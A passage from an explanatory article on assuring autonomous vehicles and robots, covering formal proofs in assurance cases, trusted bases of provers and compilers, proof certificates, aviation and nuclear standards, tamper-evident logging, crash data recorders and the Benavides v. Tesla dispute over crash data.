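Engineers can also examine what a specification permits by having a program build a controller from it. Krook tried this on a lane-change planner with a known fault, asking a synthesis tool to compute a correction. The result satisfied every formal requirement, but only by restricting the inputs the planner could receive, which a controller on the road cannot do. Krook noticed this only by reading the result. In another form the same solution had 700 states, too many to inspect. Krook puts the practical limit at about 20 if the states are closely connected. In a related study of safe stops, inspection revealed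 errors in both the model of the surroundings and the formal requirements.

### Why write the specification down at all?

The best reason to define "safe" in advance, despite these failures, is that people can find fault with a written definition, even a bad one. The case for explicit world models is similar. The draft listed which events manufacturers must report, so SAE could object that unsafe stops were missing. The rule for dark traffic lights can be stated in a sentence, so people can see which half failed in the blackout. The four-way stop worked, but the request for confirmation depended on someone answering. After changing a formal requirement, engineers can also run the proof again, which took about four minutes for the Stockholm research vehicle's stop supervisor.

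This defence catches only the gaps that critics think of, and it took a severe injury to draw attention to the pullover rule. It also works only if outsiders can read the text. The UN rules meet this condition well. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, published the draft in January 2026 with its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) and asked, among other things, whether the requirements were technically feasible.

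The objections can be quite fundamental. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that in May 2026 the expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Other experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the question again in July. A network trained only on examples also treats a dog or a moth in some particular way, but it contains no sentence that anyone could propose to amend.

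## How is a proof used as evidence before a system is approved?

Before a vehicle goes on the road, a regulator or the manufacturer's safety board has to decide whether it is safe enough. A braking proof alone is not much help, because it does not show that the vehicle's brakes match those in the model. Engineers therefore make the proof part of an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

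To build the argument, engineers divide one broad claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by a piece of evidence, such as a test report. They also state their assumptions. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions.

### An assurance case for the braking vehicle

Suppose the vehicle will work only on the dry, level roads of a private site. The top claim is that when it brakes from up to 20 m/s for a stationary obstacle, it stops short of the obstacle within 5 seconds and stays at rest. The engineers assume a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², which is just enough to meet the deadline. The top claim then depends on seven smaller ones:

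| Claim | Evidence | Does the proof support it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, the vehicle stops short of the obstacle within 5 seconds and stays at rest | Machine-checked proof | Yes |
| "At rest, short of the obstacle" is a safe state on this site | Hazard analysis, inspection of the site | No |
| The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Brake tests, then maintenance records | No |
| The sensors detect every obstacle in time, with errors inside the model's limits | Tests on the site | No |
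| The installed program follows the proven control rules | Checks on the translation into code, integration tests | Partly |
| The parking brake holds | Pull tests, field data on wear | No, the model assumes it |
| Nobody drives the vehicle off the site or in the rain | Site rules, field data | No |

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, University of York, 2026) gives a general pattern for using a formal result in such a case. A prover can show only that the formula is true in the model. The developer must also show that the formula captures the intent of the safety requirement, that the model represents the real system and its surroundings well enough, and that the people and tools involved did trustworthy work.

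The evidence can also go out of date. If a software update lengthens the vehicle's decision cycle from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, the gap it needs to accelerate safely at 19 m/s grows from about 48 m to 51 m, so a controller that still uses 48 m no longer satisfies the theorem's conditions. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) points out that assurance cases usually only cite a verification result, so a change to the system does not automatically trigger a new check. One remedy is to have a program generate the part of the argument that relies on the result. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) does this for an inspection robot, converting a model checker's results directly into Goal Structuring Notation.

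### What a reviewer has to trust

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that could be wrong without the proof check revealing it, including the program that checks the proof. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover behind the braking and aircraft proofs, keeps this part small. Its search procedures can be complex, but every step they propose has to pass through a core that applies the rules of the logic, so only a bug in the core can get a false theorem accepted. *Formally verified differential dynamic logic* (Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues, 2017) puts the core at about 1,700 lines of code. The KeYmaera X website now gives 2,000, which is still few enough for one person to read.

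*A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2020) describes what can go wrong in a larger core. An earlier prover, KeYmaera 3, applied rules automatically in more general situations than the rule's programmer might have had in mind. For example, if a vehicle starts at rest and gains 0.2 m/s in every control cycle, the claim that its speed never exceeds 0.2 m/s is false. The inductive step should fail, because a vehicle already travelling at 0.2 m/s reaches 0.4 m/s in the next cycle. But if the rule lets the proof reuse the fact that the vehicle started at rest, the step reduces to 0 + 0.2 ≤ 0.2, and the prover accepts the false claim. Whoever wrote a rule for KeYmaera 3 had to foresee every such case. KeYmaera X instead uses fixed formulas as axioms and handles the exceptions in a single substitution rule.

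Even the small core of KeYmaera X contained a subtle error in how it renamed variables. Bohrer, Rahli and their co-authors found the error when they checked the logic in two other theorem provers, Isabelle and Coq, and KeYmaera X's developers then fixed it. Bohrer and colleagues acknowledge that their new checkers have a larger trusted base, since each also relies on Isabelle or Coq. Having several checkers still helps, because a mistake would have to escape notice in all of them.

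The theorem is also part of the trusted base. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proofs, warns that a vacuous or misstated theorem can pass the checker while establishing nothing. If the braking theorem's starting condition required a gap both above 60 m and below 50 m, no vehicle could meet it, and the theorem would be true whatever the brakes did. A reviewer can rule out this error by finding one ordinary situation that meets the starting condition, such as a speed of 20 m/s with a gap of 55 m.

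### From the model to the processor

The reviewer next has to be convinced that the installed program matches the model. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the nuclear company Framatome handles this for systems that shut down reactors. Engineers draw the control logic as a diagram of connected blocks, and software turns it into machine code in two stages.

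In the first stage, a generator translates the diagram into the programming language C. A separate program then checks that the C code has exactly the blocks and connections in the diagram, and that each block runs before any block that needs its output. This second program shares no source code with the generator, so a single bug can't both cause an error and make the check miss it.

The second stage uses CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its transformations preserve a program's meaning. That proof does not cover all of CompCert. For example, it excludes the code that expands instructions for copying blocks of memory. Berard and Kreckel replaced most of this code with proven code and a much simpler unproven step. This reduced the amount of code that must be trusted without proof, and the affected functions ran 1.64 times as fast on average.

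Checking each translation takes less work than proving a whole compiler correct. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for Copilot, a language used at NASA for writing runtime monitors. The tool proves that a particular monitor and the C program generated from it respond identically to identical inputs. It exposed several bugs in Copilot. In one, the function for finding a number's sign returned 1 for zero, so a monitor using it could have classified a stationary vehicle as moving forwards.

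The tool took just under a year to build, but its users have to take more on trust. It relies on the Clang compiler and checks the program with Clang's optimisations switched off. If users switch them on for the version that flies, they have to trust Clang to optimise correctly.

When a proof is about the machine code itself, the reviewer does not have to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux process running a program for ordinary PC processors. The reviewer still has to trust the mathematical model of the processor's instructions.

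The machine code runs on hardware that can fail. If radiation flips a single bit in memory, a speed of 20 m/s (10100 in binary) can become 4 m/s (00100). The program then correctly calculates from the wrong speed that the vehicle needs 2 m to stop, but braking at 4 m/s², it actually needs 50 m. Engineers protect against this with error-correcting memory or duplicate processors, and use tests and failure rates as evidence that these protections work.

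### Why a certificate is stronger than "passed"

When a tool reports only "passed", the reviewer has to trust the whole tool, its settings and the engineer's word that it ran on the right file. A *proof certificate* contains enough detail for a separate, simpler program to recheck the result.

The model of the three-mode supervisor from the model-checking example can reach ten states, and the list of those states is a certificate that the supervisor never reports a stop while the vehicle is moving. To check it, a reviewer confirms that the starting state is on the list, that no listed state combines "stopped" with a speed above zero, and that both successors of every listed state are also on the list. This requires looking up 20 successors, which takes a few minutes by hand. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the tool found the list. If the tool returned only "passed", the reviewer couldn't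 tell from that result whether the search had crashed after three states.

A good checker can safely handle certificates even from an attacker. *Keel* (2026) presents one for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which must determine whether small programs supplied by users are safe to run there. An attacker can submit any certificate, but Keel's developers have verified that the checker rejects bad ones. The kernel must still correctly specify what the certificate has to prove.

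Producing and checking certificates takes extra computation. For a set of circuit designs, *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) reports that verifying a design and producing a certificate took at most 1.7 times as long as verifying it alone. Checking the certificate typically took about as long again. On small multipliers, the theorem prover Lean ran one part of the check as compiled code in at most 0.2 seconds, but a reviewer then had to trust Lean's compiler. Running that part in Lean's small core avoided the need to trust the compiler, but it used more than 40 GB of memory within about two minutes, even for a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers.

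Independent checking matters more now that AI produces proofs in bulk. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 software libraries. Few people will read those proofs line by line, but a reviewer can run a checker on all of them and use the time saved to read the theorems.

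### What aviation lets a proof replace

Developers of airliner software follow the DO-178C standard. Its supplement DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), is still current and lets them replace some tests with formal verification. *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013), by Moy, Ledinot and co-authors from Airbus and elsewhere, explains how this works.

Engineers who test a program also measure which parts of the code the tests ran, because code that never ran may hide a mistake. A proof does not run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other checks:

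- **Cover:** a complete proof exists for each requirement, and engineers have justified every assumption behind it.
- **Complete:** the requirements specify an output for every input. A braking rule for gaps above 42.8 m and gaps below 42.8 m would fail, because it omits a gap of exactly 42.8 m.
- **Data flow:** each output depends only on the inputs that the design names.
- **Extraneous code:** the program contains no code without a corresponding requirement. Engineers have to establish this by review or by some other non-formal analysis.

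Airbus used proof instead of testing individual functions for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Airbus began doing this before DO-333 existed, with the certification authorities' agreement. The company found that proof took less effort overall than the tests it replaced, particularly during maintenance.

Airbus still had to test the integrated software, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware. It also had to analyse the compiled code, because its proofs were about the source code. *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) suggests a way to test the compiled code. Engineers first run the integration tests with the proven conditions enabled as run-time checks. A compiler error would very probably cause one of these checks to fail. They then repeat the tests with the checks disabled and compare the outputs.

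According to Moy, no certification project had acknowledged using DO-333 five years after it appeared, largely because there was no general agreement on how to apply it. A tool whose result replaces a test may also need its own approval, called *qualification*, and NASA noted that formal tools had rarely gone through this. In 2026, Scott and colleagues still saw few successful examples of formal methods in safety-critical use. Some companies instead use formal tools to improve testing, such as Collins Aerospace, which generates test cases with model checkers. This can save hundreds of person-days, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025).

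### Standards for other machines

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends formal methods most strongly at its highest safety level. ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, recommends but does not require formal verification of software at its two highest levels. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to produce a safety case and justify their choice of methods. All three accept a formal proof as evidence but still require other evidence.

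The nuclear industry takes a similar view. Berard and Kreckel write that a verified translation "does not and will not obsolete" the validation of the complete system. In their view, its main benefits are that it justifies relying on simulations and model checks of the diagram and can support small changes to the diagram later.

Hawkins and colleagues advise developers of autonomous systems to use formal methods with caution and only in combination with testing, because it is hard to show that a model's simplifications are acceptable in a complicated environment.

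### When the proof and the test track disagree

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous places, recommends "corroborative" verification, which uses formal methods, simulation and physical trials to check one another. Trials are realistic but cover few cases, proofs cover every case but may need simplified models, and simulations fall in between. The paper also recommends concentrating the strongest methods on the most critical components, so that a developer can prove the robot's decision-making correct without having to prove everything else.

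A NASA team at Langley Research Center combined a proof with randomised tests to justify flying Copilot monitors on drones. They used the proof to show that the C code matched the specification, and the tests to show that the monitors would not crash and would stay within their time and memory limits.

The methods are most informative when they disagree. Suppose the braking vehicle has been proved to stop in time but hits a foam block on the test track. The theorem may still be true, but at least one of the claims that connect it to this vehicle is false. Engineers can use the recorded measurements to narrow down which one. If the vehicle slowed at only 3.6 m/s², the claim about the brakes is wrong. If it slowed at 4.3 m/s² and the sensors were accurate, the engineers should suspect the installed program or the theorem's wording. Either way, 500 successful stops don't offset the collision,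 because the proof was supposed to rule out every collision.

A model checker may also find that a flickering fault signal keeps the vehicle driving, even though it stopped in all 200 trials. The engineers can then reproduce the flicker on the track. If the vehicle drives on, the trials missed the problem. If it stops, the model may allow something the vehicle cannot do, but the engineers should treat the defect as real until they can explain why the model and the vehicle differ.

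A simulator can also disagree with the other evidence. If it predicts a stop after 50 m and the vehicle takes 55 m, ten thousand simulated stops with the same settings are no longer good evidence.

Agreement between a proof and a simulation is weaker evidence if they share an assumption. If both assume that the vehicle can brake at 4 m/s², they will still agree on a road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², even though the assumption is false there.

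### Does a proof make weak premises look strong?

The main criticism of proofs in assurance cases is that they make readers too confident in claims the proofs don't cover. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) gives an example case in which a model checker's result supports one subclaim and expert opinion supports the others. A reader who remembers only that the system was mathematically verified would overrate it.

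For the braking vehicle, the earlier calculation showed that 300 test stops that all reach 4 m/s² establish with 95% confidence only that at most 1% of stops fall short. If a board accepted a failure rate of one in a million for the whole case because it contained a theorem, that rate would be 10,000 times lower than the brake tests support.

The usual reply, as in the dispute over guaranteed safe AI, is that a proof makes its premises explicit. In this example, a reviewer can ask who measured the 4 m/s² figure, on which road and with what load.

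This seems right, though it helps only if reviewers can find and understand the premises. The York guidance marks the points in an argument where the developer has to justify confidence in something like the list of hazards. Scott and colleagues have their tool print a plain description beside each step it proves, because the formulas are very hard for an auditor to follow. They plan to work with auditors to find out which explanations are convincing.

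## What does the record of an action prove afterwards?

An assurance case covers how a vehicle will behave in general. After a stop or crash, an investigator needs to know what that vehicle did at the time and why. The answer usually has to come from data the vehicle recorded, which its manufacturer often holds.

### What should a record contain?

Since a brake command in a log does not prove that the vehicle stopped, a useful record has to contain more than commands. Or proposes a minimum record with nine fields for every action that an automated system considers. For the braking vehicle, with sensors accurate to within 0.5 m/s and 1 m, one record might look like this:

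| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation context | Radar and wheel-speed readings from 14:02:07.30 |
| Proposed action | Accelerate at 2 m/s² |
| State estimate | Speed 20 m/s, gap 45 m |
| State-validity evidence | Errors of at most 0.5 m/s and 1 m, no sensor fault reported |
| Active constraints | Accelerate only if the measured gap is at least 45.9 m |
| Authorization decision | Fallback |
| Fallback or modification | Brake at 5 m/s² |
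| Timing evidence | Proposal at 07.31, decision at 07.32, last chance to intervene at 07.40 |
| Audit trace | Versions of the planner and the rules, reason for the decision |

(The 45.9 m comes from the earlier formula for accelerating safely, applied to the worst speed and distance that fit the readings.)

Recording the estimate separately from the decision helps an investigator tell a bad rule from bad data. If the monitor approved acceleration at a recorded gap of 60 m, but the true gap was 42 m, the rule worked and the sensor was wrong. Investigators also need the version numbers because rules change, and applying this month's rule to last month's drive could lead them to report a false violation or miss a real one.

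The recorded times can show that a correct decision came too late. Suppose a monitor blocks 190 of 200 unsafe proposals, but 20 of those blocks come after the motor has received the command. The monitor then intervened in 95% of cases, but in time in only 85%. Someone still has to determine independently which proposals were unsafe, because the record contains only the monitor's verdict on them.

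None of the nine fields is for the measured effect. This is understandable, since Or designed the record to compare monitors, which finish their work before the action begins. The sensor readings in the next record would show what the vehicle did, but after a crash there may be no next record. An investigator therefore needs two more entries: the command as the brakes received it, and the result, for example "at rest at 14:02:11.32, gap 4.6 m".

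### How can a log show that nobody changed it?

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short number, its *hash*. In a *hash chain*, a program calculates the hash of each new log entry from the entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all earlier entries.

A toy version can use ordinary arithmetic: multiply the previous hash by 31, add the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Suppose a log contains four speeds from a braking vehicle, and someone later changes the second from 15 to 12:

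| Original entry | Hash | Altered entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 53 | 12 | 50 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 59 |

Anyone who kept the final hash, 32, can tell that the log has changed, even without a copy of the original. The toy function is easy to defeat, because changing the last speed to 75 brings the final hash back to 32. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes and is designed to make finding a different log with the same hash infeasible.

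A chain alone does not stop someone who controls the whole log, because that person can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. Preventing this takes two more steps:

1. **Signature.** The recorder holds a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a signature for the latest hash. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but producing one requires the private key.
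2. **Trusted time.** The recorder sends the latest hash to an independent timestamping service. The service adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and the time together, and sends back the result. It never needs to see the log.

The signature protects the log from tampering by outsiders, and the timestamp also protects it from tampering by the manufacturer, which may hold the private key. If the manufacturer rewrites Monday's log on Friday, the new hashes will not match the hash that the timestamping service signed on Monday.

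A timestamp proves only that the log existed by a certain time. The manufacturer could have invented the entries on Sunday and had them stamped on Monday. To rule this out, the timestamping service can publish an unpredictable number every minute, and the recorder can include that number in its next entry. If an entry contains the number from 14:02 and has a timestamp from 14:03, the recorder must have produced it within that minute.

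### What an intact log leaves open

These methods establish that the holder of a particular key recorded certain data by a certain time, and that nobody has altered the data since. The Government Publishing Office gives a similar guarantee at the end of the public copy of *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from a lawsuit against Tesla in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The office attests that nobody has altered the document since the office disseminated it. The judge signed the order in April 2025, and the attestation dates from December. The attestation does not rule out a change made before the office received the file, and it is not evidence that the judge decided correctly.

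A vehicle's log has the same limits. If the radar reads 45 m when the true gap is 35 m, the chain preserves the incorrect reading. Even an unaltered log from the Cruise robotaxi could have recorded the crash as a side impact, because the software misclassified it.

The chain also cannot reveal an event that the recorder never wrote down. If someone removes an entry from the middle, the next hash no longer matches, but if they remove the last ten entries, the remaining chain is still valid and only a later hash kept elsewhere can expose the cut. Designers can make gaps easier to notice by having the recorder write an entry every second, even when nothing happens. If three seconds of entries are missing before a collision, investigators can then tell that recording stopped or that someone removed entries, though not why.

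A log only covers the past, so an entry showing that the vehicle was at rest at 14:02 does not show that it is still at rest at 14:10.

### Enough evidence, permission to act, and safety

Some systems use records to decide whether to act. *The Verification Gap in Networked Physical AI* (Saruwatari, August 2026) considers two warehouse robots. One has a camera, reports that an aisle appears clear, and proposes that the other proceed. The second robot cannot see into the aisle. Before it may move, the warehouse's rules require a recent camera record showing a clear aisle and a radio measurement showing that nothing is moving there. Both must refer to this proposal, not an earlier one.

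A program first discards records that have expired, come from an untrusted source or belong to another proposal. If any remaining record contradicts a required claim, the program rejects the proposal. If none does, it accepts the proposal when all the supporting records are present and abstains when any are missing.

Acceptance means only that the evidence is sufficient under the rules. Saruwatari separates this from *authority*, since a robot may hold all the required records without permission to make the decision. Runtime safety is also separate, because a pallet may fall into the aisle after the decision. An independent gate therefore has to check current conditions before the robot moves. A hashed list can confirm that the decision-maker received the same set of records that another robot assembled, but in Saruwatari's words it "creates neither authority nor freshness".

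Saruwatari tested the scheme in a computer model with two robots and two claims. Each claim could be true or false. Each robot's record about each claim could be missing, invalid, supporting or conflicting, and each of two messages could arrive or get lost. The program examined all 4,096 combinations, weighting each by an assumed probability, and passed all 11 checks of its logic. For instance, an expired contradiction did not cause a rejection, and complete evidence held by an unauthorised robot did not lead to an authorised action.

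The model also compared sending records in one direction with a two-way exchange. The benefit of the exchange depends on which robot decides:

- **If the sender decides,** the other robot can supply records that the sender lacks. Before time limits were considered, this completed the evidence in additional cases with a combined probability of 8.3%.
- **If the receiver decides,** it can first report which records it already has. This reduced the average amount of evidence sent per proposal from 9.80 to 3.31 KiB (kibibytes).

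Saruwatari then added time limits and required a method to accept at least 40% of proposals in time, with at most 0.75% of those acceptances unsupported by the facts. One-way communication never met both requirements when the sender decided. The model assumes that each claim is true 90% of the time and each record is wrong 10% of the time. If a sender has only its own two supporting records, at least one of the claims is therefore false about 2.4% of the time, which is above the 0.75% limit. Records from the other robot can expose some of these errors.

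When the receiver decided, the two-way exchange could take too long. The camera record is already 20 milliseconds old at the start and expires when it is 35 milliseconds old. Processing takes 10 milliseconds, which leaves 5 for communication. If each message takes 3 milliseconds, a single message can arrive in time, but an exchange of two takes 6 milliseconds and finishes after the record has expired.

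All these results depend on invented probabilities and delays. Saruwatari says that the study did not evaluate whether the sensors were right, how well the runtime gate worked or whether the robots were physically safe. A log entry of "accepted" from such a system would show that the program found enough evidence under its rules, but the aisle could still have been blocked.

### When "success" comes too early

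A log entry can also record a command accurately but give a misleading picture of its consequences. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studied this problem in software services, including Kafka, which passes messages between programs. In one test, every Kafka server had applied an order withdrawing a program's permission to write, but a request that had passed the permission check earlier was still in progress and wrote its data afterwards.

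Santos-Grueiro uses *effect closure* for the condition that no earlier authorisation can still cause an effect the application rejects. In the Kafka case, a gate solved the problem by blocking new uses of the withdrawn permission and letting earlier requests finish before it reported success. The study did not involve physical machines, but an investigator who finds "permission to drive withdrawn: success" in a vehicle's log should similarly check whether an earlier command to accelerate was still pending.

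### What the law requires

UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping rule, also requires a *data storage system for automated driving*. It records when the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a severe failure. Each entry includes the date and the time, accurate to within a second. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation. When the memory is full, new entries may overwrite the oldest.

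These entries mainly help establish whether the driver or the system was in control. They are too coarse to show whether braking began in time, because a vehicle can travel 20 m in one second.

An *event data recorder* stores how the car moved around the time of a crash. The EU has required one in all new cars and vans since July 2024. The United States does not require them but regulates what they record if a manufacturer installs one. The usual minimum for speed has been two readings per second over the last five seconds before the crash. In December 2024, US regulators adopted a rule to increase this to ten readings per second over the last 20 seconds.

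A vehicle's event recorder typically saves data if an airbag deploys or the speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Braking at 5 m/s² changes the speed by only 2.7 km/h in that time. A vehicle that stops just short of an obstacle may therefore leave no record, so these recorders provide much less evidence about successful stops than about crashes.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Under the Act's original timetable, this requirement was to apply from 2 August 2026 to certain listed uses, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2027 to safety components of regulated products such as lifts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.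 The Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation, so its logging rule does not apply to them directly.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Neither kind of vehicle recorder has to store everything a car's software detected. The two sides in a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida fought over that data.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. While he bent down to look for a dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

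Within about three minutes of the collision, the car's computer packed its data into a file and sent it to Tesla. According to Electrek (2025), this "collision snapshot" included video, messages from the car's internal network and event-recorder data. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Tesla can use such a snapshot to make an *augmented video*, which shows what the software detected and which path it planned.

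The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, began requesting the crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla produced some diagnostic logs and recordings from the front camera, but said it could not find a snapshot and had concluded the car never sent one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla said it had searched its servers using the identification numbers of the car's computer and the trip.

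In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly examined a *forensic copy*, a duplicate of a computer's stored data made for investigation. Within minutes, the hacker found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot just after the crash. Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

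Tesla had proposed switching on the original computer to see what it contained. A forensic engineer testified for the plaintiffs that this could start automatic processes and put the snapshot at risk, so working from a copy was important. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the safety researcher Philip Koopman advises anyone with a serious Tesla crash to make sure "nobody touches the computer".

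The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case in their favour for that reason. Bloom refused in April 2025. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but did not find enough evidence that it had withheld the data on purpose or tried to destroy them. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the snapshot. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

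The jury saw an augmented video made from the recovered data. In it, the software detects a vehicle about 170 ft (52 m) away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 ft (35 m) away. It plans a path straight through the parked vehicle. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending, while Tesla argued that the same video showed an attentive driver would have had time to react.

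Both arguments assume that the recording is accurate. It shows what the software detected and when, but not how well a driver-assistance system ought to respond. Even whether the car could have stopped depends on which data one uses. Braking at 5 m/s² from 62 mph takes about 77 m, so a car that began braking 52 m away would still have hit the parked vehicle at about 16 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it in 48 m. The plaintiffs also said that the car's logs showed its radar detecting the parked vehicle from more than 350 ft (107 m), which would have left enough room to stop at either braking rate. However, a radar echo does not by itself show that the software recognised an obstacle.

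In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to Marquette Law School (2025), Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) filed a motion for a new trial later that month, partly because the jury had heard so much about its handling of the data. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla's conduct after the crash showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla argued that this conduct could not show that the car had been defective before the crash. Tesla has a good point about the car's design, since losing a file does not change how the brakes or the warnings worked.

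Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) both filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July.

According to greentheonly, Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data so much that the same recovery would no longer be possible. Protection against forgery can also keep out independent experts, who then depend on the manufacturer to find and hand over the data. The manufacturer could reduce that dependence by having its server sign a receipt containing the snapshot's hash and having the car send a copy of the receipt to an independent service. In this case, the receipt would have shown from the start that Tesla had received the snapshot, although the plaintiffs would still have needed the file to see what it contained.
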